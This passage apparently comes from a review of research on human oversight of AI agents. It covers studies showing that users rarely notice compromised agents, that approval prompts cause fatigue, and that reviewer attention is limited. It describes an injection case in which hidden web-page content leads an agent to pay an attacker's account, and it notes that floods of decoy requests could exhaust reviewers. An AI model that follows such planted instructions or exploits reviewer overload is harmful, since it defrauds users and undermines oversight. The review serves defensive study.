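People notice much less when they are using an agent to get a job done. In *Are You Sure?*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), 303 participants did tasks such as choosing a job candidate and answering email with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual, and only 2.7% correctly described the problem. A reminder beside every reply raised the reporting rate to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%.

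The alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed something wrong rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The alerts appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so in practice they would need a working detector. All the tasks contained an attack, so the study does not show how often people would have suspected an agent that was not compromised. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agents more after seeing the reminders or alerts, apparently because they took the warnings as evidence of a careful system.

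Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, which may partly explain why they did better. A busy clerk trying to clear a pile of invoices is probably more like the participants in Li and colleagues' study.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies with 48 people on the live web. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on planning, which involve people earlier, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did appear. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they recognised that their judgement was needed, and that having the controls was not enough.

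*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in a specific value. For example, a user might approve the plan "Pay the supplier's invoice," and the agent could later enter an attacker's account number. The same paper notes that asking for approval after an irreversible action only notifies the person that it happened.

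Experienced users already combine several kinds of oversight. The 17 software developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much time. One said that following it too closely defeated the purpose of using an agent.

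A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved (Hedges's g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the true gain in accuracy could be moderate.

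Asking for more approvals can make oversight worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. They also argue that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee them. Much of their evidence comes from other forms of automation and AI, so it is less certain how quickly this happens with agents. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice in the underlying work.

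*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that sending the reviewer too many requests can reduce safety. Suppose a clerk catches 80% of fraudulent payments when reviewing 20 payments a day, but only 30% when reviewing 200. If the company sends only the 20 riskiest payments, and these include 60% of the frauds, the clerk catches 48% of all frauds. Sending all 200 would reduce that to 30%. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the clerk with suspicious but harmless payments.

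For the €18,400 invoice, a useful approval screen would therefore be short and appear only when something had changed. It could show that the account number came from the supplier's web page and that all earlier payments had gone to a different account. The clerk could then phone the supplier without having to find the hidden comment or understand the altered logo.

The bogus new supplier is harder to catch this way, because there are no earlier payments to compare with. The action looks normal, and the agent's favourable summary may reassure the clerk. The clerk would need evidence from a source the supplier's page could not influence, such as a purchase order or a colleague who could confirm that the goods had arrived.
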